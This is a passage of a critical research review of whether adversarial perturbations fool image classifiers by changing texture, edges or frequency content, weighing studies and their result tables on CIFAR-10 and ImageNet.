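Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, borrowed tools that were designed to find hidden messages in images. One tool, SPAM, takes the differences between adjacent pixels and records how often one difference follows another, in 686 numbers. The other, the Spatial Rich Model, predicts each pixel from its neighbours in many ways and counts which prediction errors occur side by side, in 34,671 numbers. Both are close relatives of the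 co-occurrence matrix. Liu and colleagues attacked 40,000 ImageNet photographs through VGG-16 and trained a detector for each attack. The table gives the average accuracy on clean and attacked images, where guessing would give 50%:

| Attack | SPAM | Spatial Rich Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 2/255 | 94.6% | 97.7% |
| Iterated version, 2/255 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Deepfool | 85.2% | 94.7% |
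| Carlini and Wagner | 68.7% | 89.5% |

Even a perturbation limited to two brightness levels per pixel clearly changes the relations between neighbouring pixels. But these features were designed to detect the faint noise that a hidden message adds to an image, so the same detectors would probably also do well if trained on random noise of equal size. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and they didn't measure shape.

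In the lower rows, the simpler set of features had trouble detecting Deepfool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which both search for a very small perturbation that still causes an error. So an attack can succeed with only a slight change to local statistics. The larger set could still detect that change, so the result doesn't rule out that these attacks work through texture.

Statistics from inside a network have a different problem. On CIFAR-10, *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a PGD attack at 8/255 and a Carlini and Wagner attack both shift the means and standard deviations of feature maps, and that these values vary less from image to image after the attack. The mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of a map ignore position, and together they determine the diagonal of the Gram matrix. With $N$ positions,

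$$\frac{1}{N} G_{ii} = \mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2$$

A network such as ResNet-50 computes its class scores from the averages of its last feature maps, so any attack that changes the answer must change some of those averages. This would be true even if every map in the last layer responded to an outline, so the shift is not enough to show that the texture changed. A Gram matrix can provide independent evidence only if it comes from early layers, where the receptive fields are small, or from a network other than the one under attack. Even a different network may respond to the same perturbation, since attacks often transfer.

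There is even less evidence on edges. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which proposes edge maps as a defence, shows example images whose Canny edge maps remain almost intact under small perturbations. The checkerboard suggests that any faint change that isn't aimed at the edges should leave an edge map almost intact.

An attack aimed at edges can do better. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) describes small perturbations that mislead an edge detector and also fool image classifiers. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which makes it rely more on shape, scored six points lower than an ordinary ImageNet network against one version of the attack and six points higher against another. So an attack can stay within the budget and still disrupt the edges that a network detects, even if a person sees the outline unchanged.

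### Borji's comparison of texture and edges

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of measure is recent, but it concerns an unusual attack. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, visible perturbations that make an image hard for a person to recognise while the model still classifies it correctly. The method lowers the loss for the true class, whereas an ordinary attack raises it, and sets a minimum Euclidean length for the perturbation instead of a maximum. These images can show how one kind of computed change affects texture and edges, but they are only indirect evidence about changes that cause errors.

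For CIFAR-10, Borji computed the F1 agreement between Canny edge maps and the cosine similarity between sets of co-occurrence statistics. He attacked a ResNet-18 and later a small vision transformer, and both kept the right answer throughout:

| Minimum length of the change | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18: edge agreement | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18: texture similarity | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
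| Transformer: edge agreement | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Transformer: texture similarity | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a ResNet-152 on Imagenette and even larger changes, texture similarity again fell to 0, while edge agreement fell to about 0.21. Borji concludes that the attack destroys texture far faster than shape.

That conclusion fits the right side of the table better than the left. An ordinary 8/255 attack on a CIFAR-10 image produces a perturbation of length at most 1.7, which falls between the first two columns. At length 1, texture similarity is higher than edge agreement for both networks, and at 2.5 it is still higher for the transformer. The two scores also have different scales, so it isn't clear that 0.57 on one means better preservation than 0.30 on the other.

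The scores of 0.00 are puzzling, because contrast is never negative and homogeneity and energy are always positive. A plain cosine between two sets of these values should therefore hardly ever be 0.00. The score probably involves some rescaling beyond the cosine that Borji defines, and that rescaling may affect how quickly the score collapses.

The edge scores should be compared with a chance baseline too. If a fifth of the pixels in the clean map and a third of those in the perturbed map were edges, two unrelated maps would still have an F1 of 0.25. The value of 0.31 at the largest size may therefore be mostly coincidence. Borji also trained a classifier on edge maps alone. Its accuracy fell from 60% on clean images to 10.5% at length 16, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the surviving edges no longer identified the object, at least for this classifier.

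Borji also computed the cosine similarity between Gram matrices, which stayed near 1 at every size. He attributes this to overall colour energy dominating the matrices, and treats the co-occurrence score as the meaningful one. The cosine also ignores overall scale. If every filter response doubled, the Gram matrix would quadruple and the cosine would still be exactly 1, whereas squared differences would detect the change. Borji may be right, but it is still a concern that two standard texture measures disagreed so much on the same images, with one indicating a complete change in texture and the other almost no change.

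His experiment does include a noise control, but for how recognisable the images are. For each perturbed image, he made another by adding Gaussian noise of the same length as the perturbation. At length 8 on CIFAR-10, a second network, VGG-11, recognised 64% of the attacked images and 15% of the noisy ones. CLIP recognised 66% and 17%. On Imagenette the order reversed, and at the largest size CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones. In a pilot with five people, the difference on CIFAR-10 was too small to distinguish from chance.

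This control shows that the direction of the change matters for recognition, not only its size. It cannot show that the attack specifically targets texture, because Borji didn't report edge agreement or co-occurrence similarity for the noisy images. On CIFAR-10, random noise harmed recognition more than the attack did, so it might well have lowered the texture score just as fast.

If the perturbations preserve edges but not texture, a model that relies on shape should lose less accuracy on these images than one that relies on texture. Borji tested this by comparing the vision transformer, which he expected to be more shape-based, with a convolutional network on images made against another convolutional network. He divided each model's accuracy on these images by its accuracy on clean images. Contrary to the prediction, the transformer's ratio was 0.08 to 0.11 lower than the convolutional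 network's at lengths of 2.5 and above.

Borji concludes from this that texture bias doesn't explain the gap between people and models on these images. But the comparison favours the convolutional network, because perturbations often transfer best between similar designs, and here a transferred perturbation helps the second model give the right answer. The transformer was also small and trained only on CIFAR-10, and its shape bias was assumed from research on other transformers. The failure still removes one piece of support for the idea that a usable outline survives in these images.

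### Are perturbations high-frequency noise?

Far more studies have looked at frequency. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images and compared them with the originals using a discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. For each frequency they averaged the relative change over the images:

$$\text{RCT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\text{DCT}(x'_i) - \text{DCT}(x_i)}{\text{DCT}(x_i)} \right|$$

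By this measure, all four attacks changed mostly the middle and high frequencies. One of them, SimBA, just tries random changes and keeps those that lower the probability the model gives the right answer.

Much of this pattern comes from the denominator, because natural images have little energy at high frequencies. According to *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images falls roughly with the square of the frequency. It is therefore about 64 times weaker for a wave that repeats 16 times across the image than for one that repeats twice. Noise that is equally strong at both frequencies will look about 64 times as strong relative to the image at the higher one. Wang and colleagues had no random-noise control, and their per-pixel budgets of 0.15 and 0.2 were about five to six times the usual 8/255.

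They also gave a theoretical reason why attacks would use high frequencies more than low ones. They proved that the total absolute change to an image is at least as large as the change in its lowest-frequency coefficient, and inferred that low-frequency changes require a larger total change. But the same bound holds for every frequency, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Each Fourier coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of absolute value 1, so it cannot change by more than the total absolute change to the pixels.

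Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured the perturbation without dividing by the image. They ran PGD on a whole test set and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that caused errors. For a standard model, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. This spectrum, which Gaussian noise also has, is high-frequency only compared with that of natural images. For an adversarially trained model, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images.

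So the two studies disagree more about the standard for judging the perturbations than about the perturbations themselves. Yin and colleagues also found that their standard models were sensitive to added waves of every frequency except the very lowest. Removing high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression, is therefore a poor defence, because an attacker can find errors at other frequencies.

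Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, supplied the missing control. They divided the energy of the image at each frequency $r$ by the energy of the perturbation $\Delta x$ at the same frequency:

$$\text{SNR}(r) = \frac{\text{ESD}_r(x)}{\text{ESD}_r(\Delta x)}$$

The energy spectral density (ESD) at a given frequency is the average squared strength of all waves of that frequency, whatever their direction. Luo and colleagues gave every perturbation 10% of the clean image's energy, and compared fast gradient sign and PGD attacks with white noise and several other corruptions. The signal-to-noise ratio fell steeply with frequency for both the attacks and white noise. White noise has the same energy at every frequency, so its ratio falls only because the image has less energy at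 higher frequencies.

This is the only one of these studies that compares attacks and random noise of equal size on the same scale, and the attacks didn't stand out as a separate kind of change. But the perturbations were large. In an image with a root-mean-square brightness of one half, a perturbation with 10% of the image's energy typically changes a pixel by about 40 levels, five times the usual limit.

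The frequencies where an attack concentrates its energy also depend on the data. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that the perturbation frequencies that most affected a standard model's output were high on CIFAR-10 but low to middle on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. When they removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet. They also note that the sign function, which per-pixel attacks apply to the gradient, turns some low-frequency content into high frequencies. It turns a smooth gradient into flat areas with abrupt borders, so part of the grain in a perturbation may come from the attack formula rather than from what the network has learned.

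Other papers also found this dependence on the data and the model. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reported differences between datasets and architectures. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that the spectrum of a perturbation closely resembles the attacked model's sensitivity to each frequency. The most convincing test is in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), which reversed the frequency content of CIFAR-10 images so that low frequencies became high ones. The perturbations computed during adversarial training flipped too, with hardly any energy left at low frequencies, so the attack targets the frequencies that carry information about the class, whether they are low or high.

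### High frequency is not the same as texture

A pattern can be a texture without being high-frequency, or the reverse. The blotches on a giraffe that fills the picture are a texture, but they repeat at a low frequency, only a few times across the image. A sharp outline needs high frequencies as well as low ones. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) points out that a Gaussian blur, which removes high frequencies, softens strong and weak edges alike, while a median filter removes mainly the weak edges and noise.

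Different patterns can also have the same spectrum. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the changes that fog makes to a photograph. Training on this "fog noise" reduced accuracy at the highest fog severity from 74% to 46%, whereas it should have helped if only the spectrum mattered.

A spectrum of strengths also leaves out position, which distinguishes a contour from a surface pattern. For example, the earlier attack on a leopard draws a faint dark ring around the head so that the network detects a mane. If the same ring were moved onto the spotted coat, it would disturb the spots instead of suggesting a mane, but the strengths in the ring's Fourier spectrum would stay the same.

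## Is the texture change what causes the misclassification?

A perturbation can change an image's texture but cause the error in some other way, as in the example of the mug on the grainy table. To test whether the texture change is the cause, some researchers have made models rely less on texture and checked whether attacks still succeed. Others decompose attacked images to find which part of the perturbation produces the error.

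### The argument that texture is the cause

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, argue that adversarial errors come mainly from changes in texture. They reason that standard networks depend on texture, which is highly redundant, so adversarial noise can easily be added to it, whereas a faint change can hardly move an outline. They also cite an earlier finding that attacks often perturb a patch of the image until it resembles the texture of the wrong class. In their example, a network misclassifies a panda as a monkey because a patch of the panda's skin, taken alone, looks like a monkey's face.

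But a monkey's face is an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, so this example involves local shape at least as much as texture. It only shows that an attack can add local evidence for the wrong class.

Luo and colleagues changed the early layers of the network to make texture harder to use. Before training, they picked random positions in every feature map of those layers and fixed the outputs there at zero for both training and testing. Some versions kept 30% of the outputs and others only 10%. With most neighbouring outputs missing, later filters should be worse at detecting fine patterns but still able to detect contours.

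They checked this on ImageNet photographs that both a standard ResNet-18 and an altered 10% version classified correctly. After they cut each photograph into 16 patches and shuffled them, the standard network classified 84% correctly and the altered one 57%. On stylised versions of the photographs, which keep the outlines but not the textures, the standard network classified 15% correctly and the altered one 20%. So the altered network seems to use texture less, though its gain on stylised images is small.

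Its resistance to transferred attacks improved far more. Luo and colleagues made PGD perturbations with a budget of 16/255 for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, then applied them to several versions of ResNet-18. Of the images each version classified correctly when clean, the standard version still classified 14% correctly under attack, the 30% version 87% and the 10% version 97%. Their accuracy on clean images was 95.3%, 91.8% and 87.7% respectively. We would expect this pattern if texture changes cause adversarial errors.

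### Attackers who know the defence

However, those perturbations were made for a different network. When Luo and colleagues ran PGD directly on the 30% version, the network classified only 2.9% of images correctly at 8/255, the usual perturbation limit, compared with 0.02% for the standard ResNet-18. At 2/255, the figures were 49% and 24%. The altered network is therefore harder to attack, but an attacker with full access can still make it misclassify nearly every image at 8/255.

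Another of their tests suggests why the transfer results were so good. They made perturbations for one 30% network and applied them to another with different starting weights. At 16/255, the second network classified 37% of the images correctly, compared with 78% when the perturbations came from a standard ResNet-18. Much of the protection therefore came from the mismatch between the standard ResNet-18 and the 30% network. The 30% network still did better than a standard ResNet-18, which classified only 6% correctly when the perturbations came from another standard ResNet-18.

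Luo and colleagues object that the direct attacks shouldn't count, because perturbations made for their altered networks contain recognisable parts of the wrong class, such as a frog's mouth, and may fool people too. They showed 13 people 50 pairs of attacked images each and asked which image fitted the wrong label better. On average, people chose the altered network's image about 32 times and the standard network's 18 times. This is some evidence that the attacks had begun to change the shapes in the images. But the example pictures used budgets of at least 16/255, and some used 64/255. The attacks still caused errors on half of the images at 2/255, which is too small to draw a noticeable frog's mouth.

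Other defences give the network edges directly. *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposed one system that classifies the edge map alone and another that first fills the edge map with newly generated texture. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), adding edge features increased robustness but significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. Sun and colleagues report that the second system recovers some of that accuracy, and that the benefit depends on the data and on how the system uses the edges.

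In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji gave a ResNet-18 each image's Canny edge map as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. Most of his best results also involve adversarial training, but he tested some networks without it. Under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, these networks classified 1.8% of images correctly without the edge map and 1.9% with it. When Borji discarded the attacked edge map and computed a new one from the perturbed image, accuracy rose to 30.6%.

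So the edge channel helped only after Borji added a step that the attack didn't account for. PGD needs a gradient, and Canny provides no useful one because its output is all or nothing at each pixel. Borji also trained a classifier on the output of HED, a neural network edge detector that does provide gradients. On Imagenette, both the fast gradient sign method and a five-step PGD attack at 8/255 completely fooled this classifier. A classifier trained on Canny edges remained largely robust to the same images, but they had been optimised for HED. A more demanding attack would run the real Canny detector at every step and use an imitation of it only to estimate the gradient. Borji trained such an imitation for handwritten digits, but used it only to make images that he then tested on the Canny classifier.

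He suggests that any attack on his main defence would have to alter the edges enough for people to notice. The HED result makes this doubtful, because a perturbation within the usual size limit changed a network's edge map enough to ruin the classification.

The gains with adversarial training also varied. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding recomputed edges raised accuracy under PGD from 45.0% to 66.1% with Borji's own training procedure. With two faster forms of adversarial training, it raised accuracy by only 3.5 and 0.3 percentage points.

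### Taking attacked images apart

The most direct test of whether attacks work by changing texture is in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* (2022). Chitic, Topal and Leprévost used ten standard ImageNet networks: three DenseNets, three ResNets, two VGGs, MobileNet and MNASNet. They picked ten pairs of classes at random, such as acorn and rhinoceros beetle, or hippopotamus and trifle. For each pair, they took ten photographs of the first class and tried to make every network classify them as the second.

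One attack was a targeted version of BIM with five steps of 2/255. The other was an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the network's output probabilities. It starts with 40 copies of a photograph, changes random pixels, and keeps and recombines the copies with the highest probability for the target class. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

Chitic and colleagues kept an image only if the network gave the target class a probability of at least 0.999. Of the 1,000 combinations of photograph and network, BIM met this standard in 549 and the evolutionary attack in 716. Both met it in 437, so the analysis covers that many images from each attack, made from 84 photographs.

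They first put patches of the attacked image into the clean photograph, one at a time. Almost every patch raised the probability of the target class and lowered that of the original class, even when it was only 16 pixels wide. But no single patch, even one covering a quarter of the image, made the network classify the image as the target class.

A texture attack could also fail this test, so the result is weaker evidence against texture than it may seem. Many of these networks average their last feature maps, so a pattern that covers a quarter of the image contributes only about a quarter of what it would if it covered the whole image.

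Next they cut whole attacked images into patches and shuffled them. This keeps most of the local pattern but disrupts the layout. The table gives the share of images that the network assigned to each class:

| Patches | Original class: clean | Original class: evolutionary | Original class: BIM | Target class: evolutionary | Target class: BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.4% | 62.3% | 22.3% | 4.5% | 41.8% |
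| 16 | 67.6% | 39.3% | 15.8% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| 49 | 18.0% | 9.2% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The evidence for the target class seems to depend heavily on layout in BIM's images, and almost completely in those from the evolutionary attack. Shuffling four patches left the target class in place in 41.8% of BIM's images, whereas the original class survived in 88.4% of clean photographs. With 16 patches, the relative gap was larger. If BIM worked by covering the image with the target's texture, the two classes should survive shuffling at about the same rate.

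The damage to the original class was more durable. After BIM and a four-patch shuffle, only 22.3% of the images returned to their original class. An untargeted attack only has to stop the classifier from choosing the original class, so weakening local evidence for that class could be enough, and that evidence may well include texture.

Chitic and colleagues also removed one band of frequencies at a time from the attacked images. For both attacks, removing low frequencies reduced the probability of the target class more than removing high ones. BIM's perturbations were mostly low-frequency, while those of the evolutionary attack resembled white noise. The removal results count against the idea that the attacks work through fine texture, but they don't rule out texture altogether, because coarser textures can have low frequencies.

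Finally, they examined the layer just before the class scores. Each unit has a positive weight for the classes it supports and a negative weight for those it counts against. In the eight networks other than the VGGs, BIM increased the activation of 64% to 75% of the units that support the target class, and of 60% to 68% of those that count against the original class. Among the units that support the original class, activation rose in about as many as it fell. In the VGGs, most units in these groups didn't change at all.

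So the attacks seem to add evidence for the target and against the original class more than they remove evidence for the original class. An attack that mainly erased a bear's fur texture should have lowered the activations of the units that support "brown bear". But the percentages count every unit equally, so a large drop in the few units that matter most could barely change them.

Chitic and colleagues tried a similar analysis of the convolutional layers, where texture would be easier to identify. Adversarial and random noise gave identical results, which they took as a sign that those layers need a more detailed method.

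### Transfer to networks with more or less texture bias

Chitic and colleagues also compared three related networks that differ in texture bias. BagNet-17, which classifies images from patches 17 pixels wide, has the strongest bias, followed by a standard ResNet-50 and then a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. They attacked each network and gave the resulting images to the other two, which never classified them as the target class.

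The adversarial images made for ResNet-50 did, however, lower the probability of the original class in BagNet-17, by an average of 0.15 for the evolutionary attack and 0.22 for BIM. In the Stylized-ImageNet network, that probability changed by 0.01 or less. Chitic and colleagues reason that a network with a strong texture bias gives a class a high probability when the image contains much of its texture. On this assumption, the drop in BagNet-17 shows that the attacks changed texture. But BagNet-17's own adversarial images lowered the original-class probability in ResNet-50 by only 0.03 and 0.05, so Chitic and colleagues conclude that a texture change is not enough to cause the error. They think the texture change is probably a side effect of the attack, but they note that the images had more effect on networks with more texture bias.

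The conclusion may be right, but the transfer results don't support it much. BagNet-17 cannot recognise a pattern wider than its patches, even if ResNet-50 uses that pattern. Because BagNet has no access to global shape, any attack on it must work through local evidence. If that attack has little effect on ResNet-50, this may be because the two networks respond to different local patterns, and the attack could still have fooled BagNet by changing texture.

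Targeted attacks also rarely transferred between networks. Among the ten standard networks, another network chose the target class for none of the evolutionary images and 5.4% of the BIM images. Because transfer is this rare, its failure among three networks provides almost no evidence about texture.

The greater effect on BagNet is also ambiguous, because BagNet might be more sensitive to any faint noise. Chitic and colleagues didn't compare its drop in probability with the drop caused by random noise of equal size.

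BagNet also produced heatmaps from every 17-pixel patch of the clean and attacked images. The original class lost the most support in BagNet in the same places where the perturbation had the greatest effect on the attacked network. This would fit a texture explanation, but both changes may simply be concentrated on the object. Support for the target class rose in more scattered places, and the original class remained dominant on the object.

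Another result suggests that part of the perturbation is local and shared between networks. When Chitic and colleagues cut the images into 56-pixel patches and shuffled them, BIM changed other networks' probability for the original class more than it did on unshuffled images in 64% of cases. They suggest that patches of this size hide the original object but are large enough for adversarial features to form. But shuffling also makes a network less certain, and a probability near one half moves more easily than one near 0 or 1. Comparing the scores before the softmax would avoid this problem.

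### How far the shuffling results go

The shuffling results are the best evidence for the side-effect view, but shuffling damages texture as well as shape, as it did in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues. The clean images are an imperfect baseline for this damage because an attack is tuned to the exact position of each pixel. The last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have one position for every 32 pixels of the image, so moving a patch by 56 or 112 pixels shifts it relative to that grid. This shift could weaken a finely tuned perturbation more than a real object, even if both consisted entirely of texture.

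Chitic and colleagues also used only one random order for each patch size. The 41.8% therefore comes from a single rearrangement of four patches, and another might have given a different figure.

The uneven selection of images also limits the result. Of the 437 combinations, 66 start from mountain bikes, 62 from acorns and only four from brown bears. The example that illustrates most of the tests is the only brown bear in the ResNet-50 set.

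Keeping only attacks with a probability of at least 0.999 excludes those that barely succeed, which may work differently. This cutoff probably doesn't explain the poor transfer, since Luo and colleagues found that less confident attacks transferred worse. It might make the shuffling test look more favorable to texture, because a very confident attack can lose more evidence before the target class drops out.

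The test therefore gives fairly good reason to doubt that these attacks work by adding the target class's texture to the image. It doesn't show whether these attacks, or untargeted ones, stop the classifier from recognizing the original class partly by disrupting that class's texture.

### Does less texture bias make a model robust?

If texture changes cause most adversarial errors, a model that relies less on texture should resist small perturbations better, even without adversarial training. This has to be tested without adversarial training because such training makes networks both more robust and more shape-biased (*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, 2020). Finding both in an adversarially trained model therefore doesn't show that one caused the other.

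The Stylized-ImageNet images made by Geirhos and colleagues allow a fairly clean comparison. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, trained ResNet-50s on ordinary ImageNet, on Stylized-ImageNet and on both, without adversarial training. They then attacked ordinary ImageNet images with three steps of PGD and measured the accuracy that remained:

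| Training images | Budget 3/32 | Budget 3/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.1% | 34.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 39.6% | 25.5% |
| Both | 53.9% | 38.5% |

The network trained only on stylised images did worst, although such training produces the strongest shape bias. Part of its deficit must come from its lower accuracy on clean photographs. Measuring each network's loss as a share of its accuracy at the smaller budget reduces that problem. At the larger budget, the stylised network lost 36% of that accuracy, the ordinary one 33% and the one trained on both kinds of image 29%. Training on both made the network slightly more robust, but reducing texture bias further by training only on stylised images did not.

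These budgets are almost certainly Euclidean lengths, since a standard network would be unlikely to classify half of the images correctly if every colour value could change by 24 levels. A length of 3/16 is about 1/65 of the greatest length that the usual budget of 8/255 allows at this image size. The advantage of training on both sets would probably disappear well before that budget, where a standard model has almost no accuracy left.

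*Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) reports a more encouraging result. Training networks to consider both cues, using images with conflicting shape and texture, improved their accuracy on ImageNet under fast gradient sign attacks. But these attacks take only one step, and resisting them is poor evidence of robustness. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a standard ResNet-18 kept 51% of its correct answers under a fast gradient sign attack at 4/255, but only 3% under PGD, which takes several steps, with the same budget.

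The benefits of shape bias are also in doubt beyond adversarial perturbations, mostly for corrupted or unfamiliar images, which nobody has altered to fool the model. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) treats the claim that more shape bias makes a model more robust as only a hypothesis. It cites a study that suppressed texture in the training images but kept the shape, and found no clear causal relationship between shape bias and robustness.

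Comparing vision transformers with older convolutional networks is a less suitable test, although many transformers rely more on shape. The two often differ in training data and image augmentation as well as architecture, so a difference in robustness could have several causes. Borji's comparison, in which a small transformer lost more accuracy than a convolutional network on his transferred images, has the same problem. A better test would directly attack two transformers with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy but different texture bias.

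Even in a perfect comparison of this kind, finding that a shape-biased model remains vulnerable wouldn't rule out texture as the cause of the standard model's errors, because a new attack can exploit whatever the shape-biased model uses instead. The Stylized-ImageNet results show that adversarial errors don't require a strong texture bias, but they don't show what caused any particular error in a standard ResNet-50.

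Testing this requires changing the perturbation while keeping the model fixed. One could restore an attacked image's original texture statistics, measured in the early layers of a different network, while changing the rest of the perturbation as little as possible. If the texture change caused the error, the model should then classify the image correctly, and adding only the texture change to the clean image should reproduce the error. Both tests would need a control that removes or adds an equally large part of the perturbation but has little effect on the texture statistics, because weakening almost any part of a finely tuned perturbation may be enough to restore the correct answer.

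## What do the perturbations of standard models look like when they are drawn?

A single perturbation made for a standard model usually looks like coloured static when drawn. Researchers have obtained recognisable sharks, frogs and nails from such models by averaging many perturbations or by changing what the attack optimises. These shapes may come from the network, the attack or the way the perturbations were drawn. Only shapes that come from the network would help to explain what ordinary attacks exploit.

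### From numbers to a picture

Subtracting the original image from the attacked one leaves three numbers per pixel, each between −8 and 8 brightness levels if the budget is 8/255. A screen cannot show negative brightness, so a common solution is to multiply the perturbation $\delta$ by some factor $k$ and centre it on middle grey:

$$\text{displayed value} = 128 + k\,\delta$$

With $k = 1$, all values lie between 120 and 136, and the picture looks almost blank. With $k = 10$, they run from 48 to 208, and the same perturbation looks like strong, colourful noise.

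Multiplying a perturbation by too large a factor hides differences in size. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which attacks models that take in both images and text, shows a perturbation with a budget of 16 levels, multiplied by ten. Many of its values are near 15 or −15, which would be displayed as 278 and −22. A screen can only show values from 0 to 255, so the picture shows whether these values are positive or negative but not exactly how large they are. A separate map of the sizes looks block-like, which matches the way this attack processes the image in patches.

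Another option is to stretch each perturbation to fill the whole brightness range. A perturbation that changes pixels by at most one level then looks as strong as one that changes them by up to eight, and a single extreme pixel can make everything else look a uniform grey.

There are also choices about how to draw colour. If every channel moves up or down by the full budget, a pixel can have only eight colours, and the picture looks like confetti. Averaging the channels removes the colours but can hide changes. A pixel looks untouched, for example, if its red value rises by eight levels, its green falls by eight and its blue stays the same. Drawing absolute values avoids this problem, but if every channel changes by exactly eight levels, the picture is a flat grey rectangle, whatever pattern the signs form.

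Saving or resizing the image can remove the perturbation. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by about a third of a level. Rounding the attacked image to whole levels before subtracting the original would erase this perturbation. Shrinking the picture to fit on a page averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine grain and makes coarse patterns stand out.

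Clipping can make a perturbation falsely resemble the original image. Attacks usually clip pixel values to the valid brightness range, so a pure white pixel can only get darker and a pure black one can only get lighter. The perturbation then contains a faint negative of the image, even if the attack chose every sign at random. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, drew perturbations of a lemon photograph with and without clipping. The clipped version had colours and contours closer to the real lemon, so they left clipping out of their experiments.

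### How the budget shapes the picture

Under a per-pixel budget, the fast gradient sign step changes nearly every value by the same amount. Under a Euclidean budget $\rho$, the best small perturbation instead makes each change proportional to the input gradient $g$:

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

If 1% of the numbers in an image have a gradient 100 times as large as the rest, the Euclidean perturbation puts 99% of its squared length on them, while the sign step puts 1%.

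Perturbations from iterated attacks are a little less uniform, because the gradient at a pixel can change sign between steps. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes per-pixel perturbations as high-frequency noise over the whole image. The sign function alone would make them cover the whole image, so this coverage is not evidence that the classifier relies on the background.

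### Why one perturbation looks like noise

A Euclidean perturbation represents the gradient more faithfully, but for a standard model the gradient itself usually looks noisy. Menn and colleagues give a simple example that helps explain why. If two pixels always have the same value, a linear classifier's score depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 10 and −9 give the same score as 0.5 and 0.5, so ordinary training does little to favour the even pair. But in a picture of the gradient, the uneven pair appears as a bright dot beside a dark one. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly equal, so a network can contain many such pairs.

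Menn and colleagues suggest that the perturbations are also incomplete, because each network learns only some of the features that identify a class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) instead suggests that non-robust features are generally unrecognisable to people and therefore look like noise when isolated. If so, removing noise from a perturbation might not reveal anything familiar.

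The perturbations are not random, even if they look it. When Menn and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.02 of the brightness range, about five levels, the average accuracy of four ImageNet networks barely changed, from 81.8% to 82.0%. Perturbations of the same size, made for ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method, reduced its accuracy from 83% to zero.

### Averaging over 270 networks

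If the noise differs between networks but some pattern stays the same, averaging should reveal the pattern. Menn and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. They used 270 networks and made ten copies of each photograph per network, each with slightly different random noise. The average perturbation for an image $x$ was

$$\bar{\delta}(x) = \frac{1}{2700}\sum_{i=1}^{270}\,\sum_{c=1}^{10} \delta_i(x + z_{i,c})$$

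where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation computed for network $i$ and $z_{i,c}$ is the noise added to copy $c$.

For untargeted attacks, the averages looked like faint negatives of the photographs. In one, the outline of a shark was visible. Menn and colleagues call this masking, because adding the negative reduces the contrast of the features that identify the object. To draw the negative, they reversed the signs and matched the mean and spread of the values to those of ordinary ImageNet images. This adjustment can give a very faint shape the contrast of a photograph, but it doesn't add a shape.

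Twelve people labelled each quarter of the pictures made with the basic iterative method, choosing from the 20 classes. After Menn and colleagues dropped the best and worst participant in each group, the rest were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The classes included great white shark, pizza and lemon, so a rough outline would often have been enough to pick the right one.

For the other comparisons they used networks instead of people. The table compares perturbations made for ResNet-50 alone with the averages. Recognition is how often VGG-16 assigned the drawn perturbation to the photograph's class. The accuracy columns show how three networks other than ResNet-50 performed when each perturbation was added to the photographs, with every value set to plus or minus 0.02:

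| Attack | Recognition: one network | Recognition: average | Accuracy: one network | Accuracy: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 5.5% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 13.2% |
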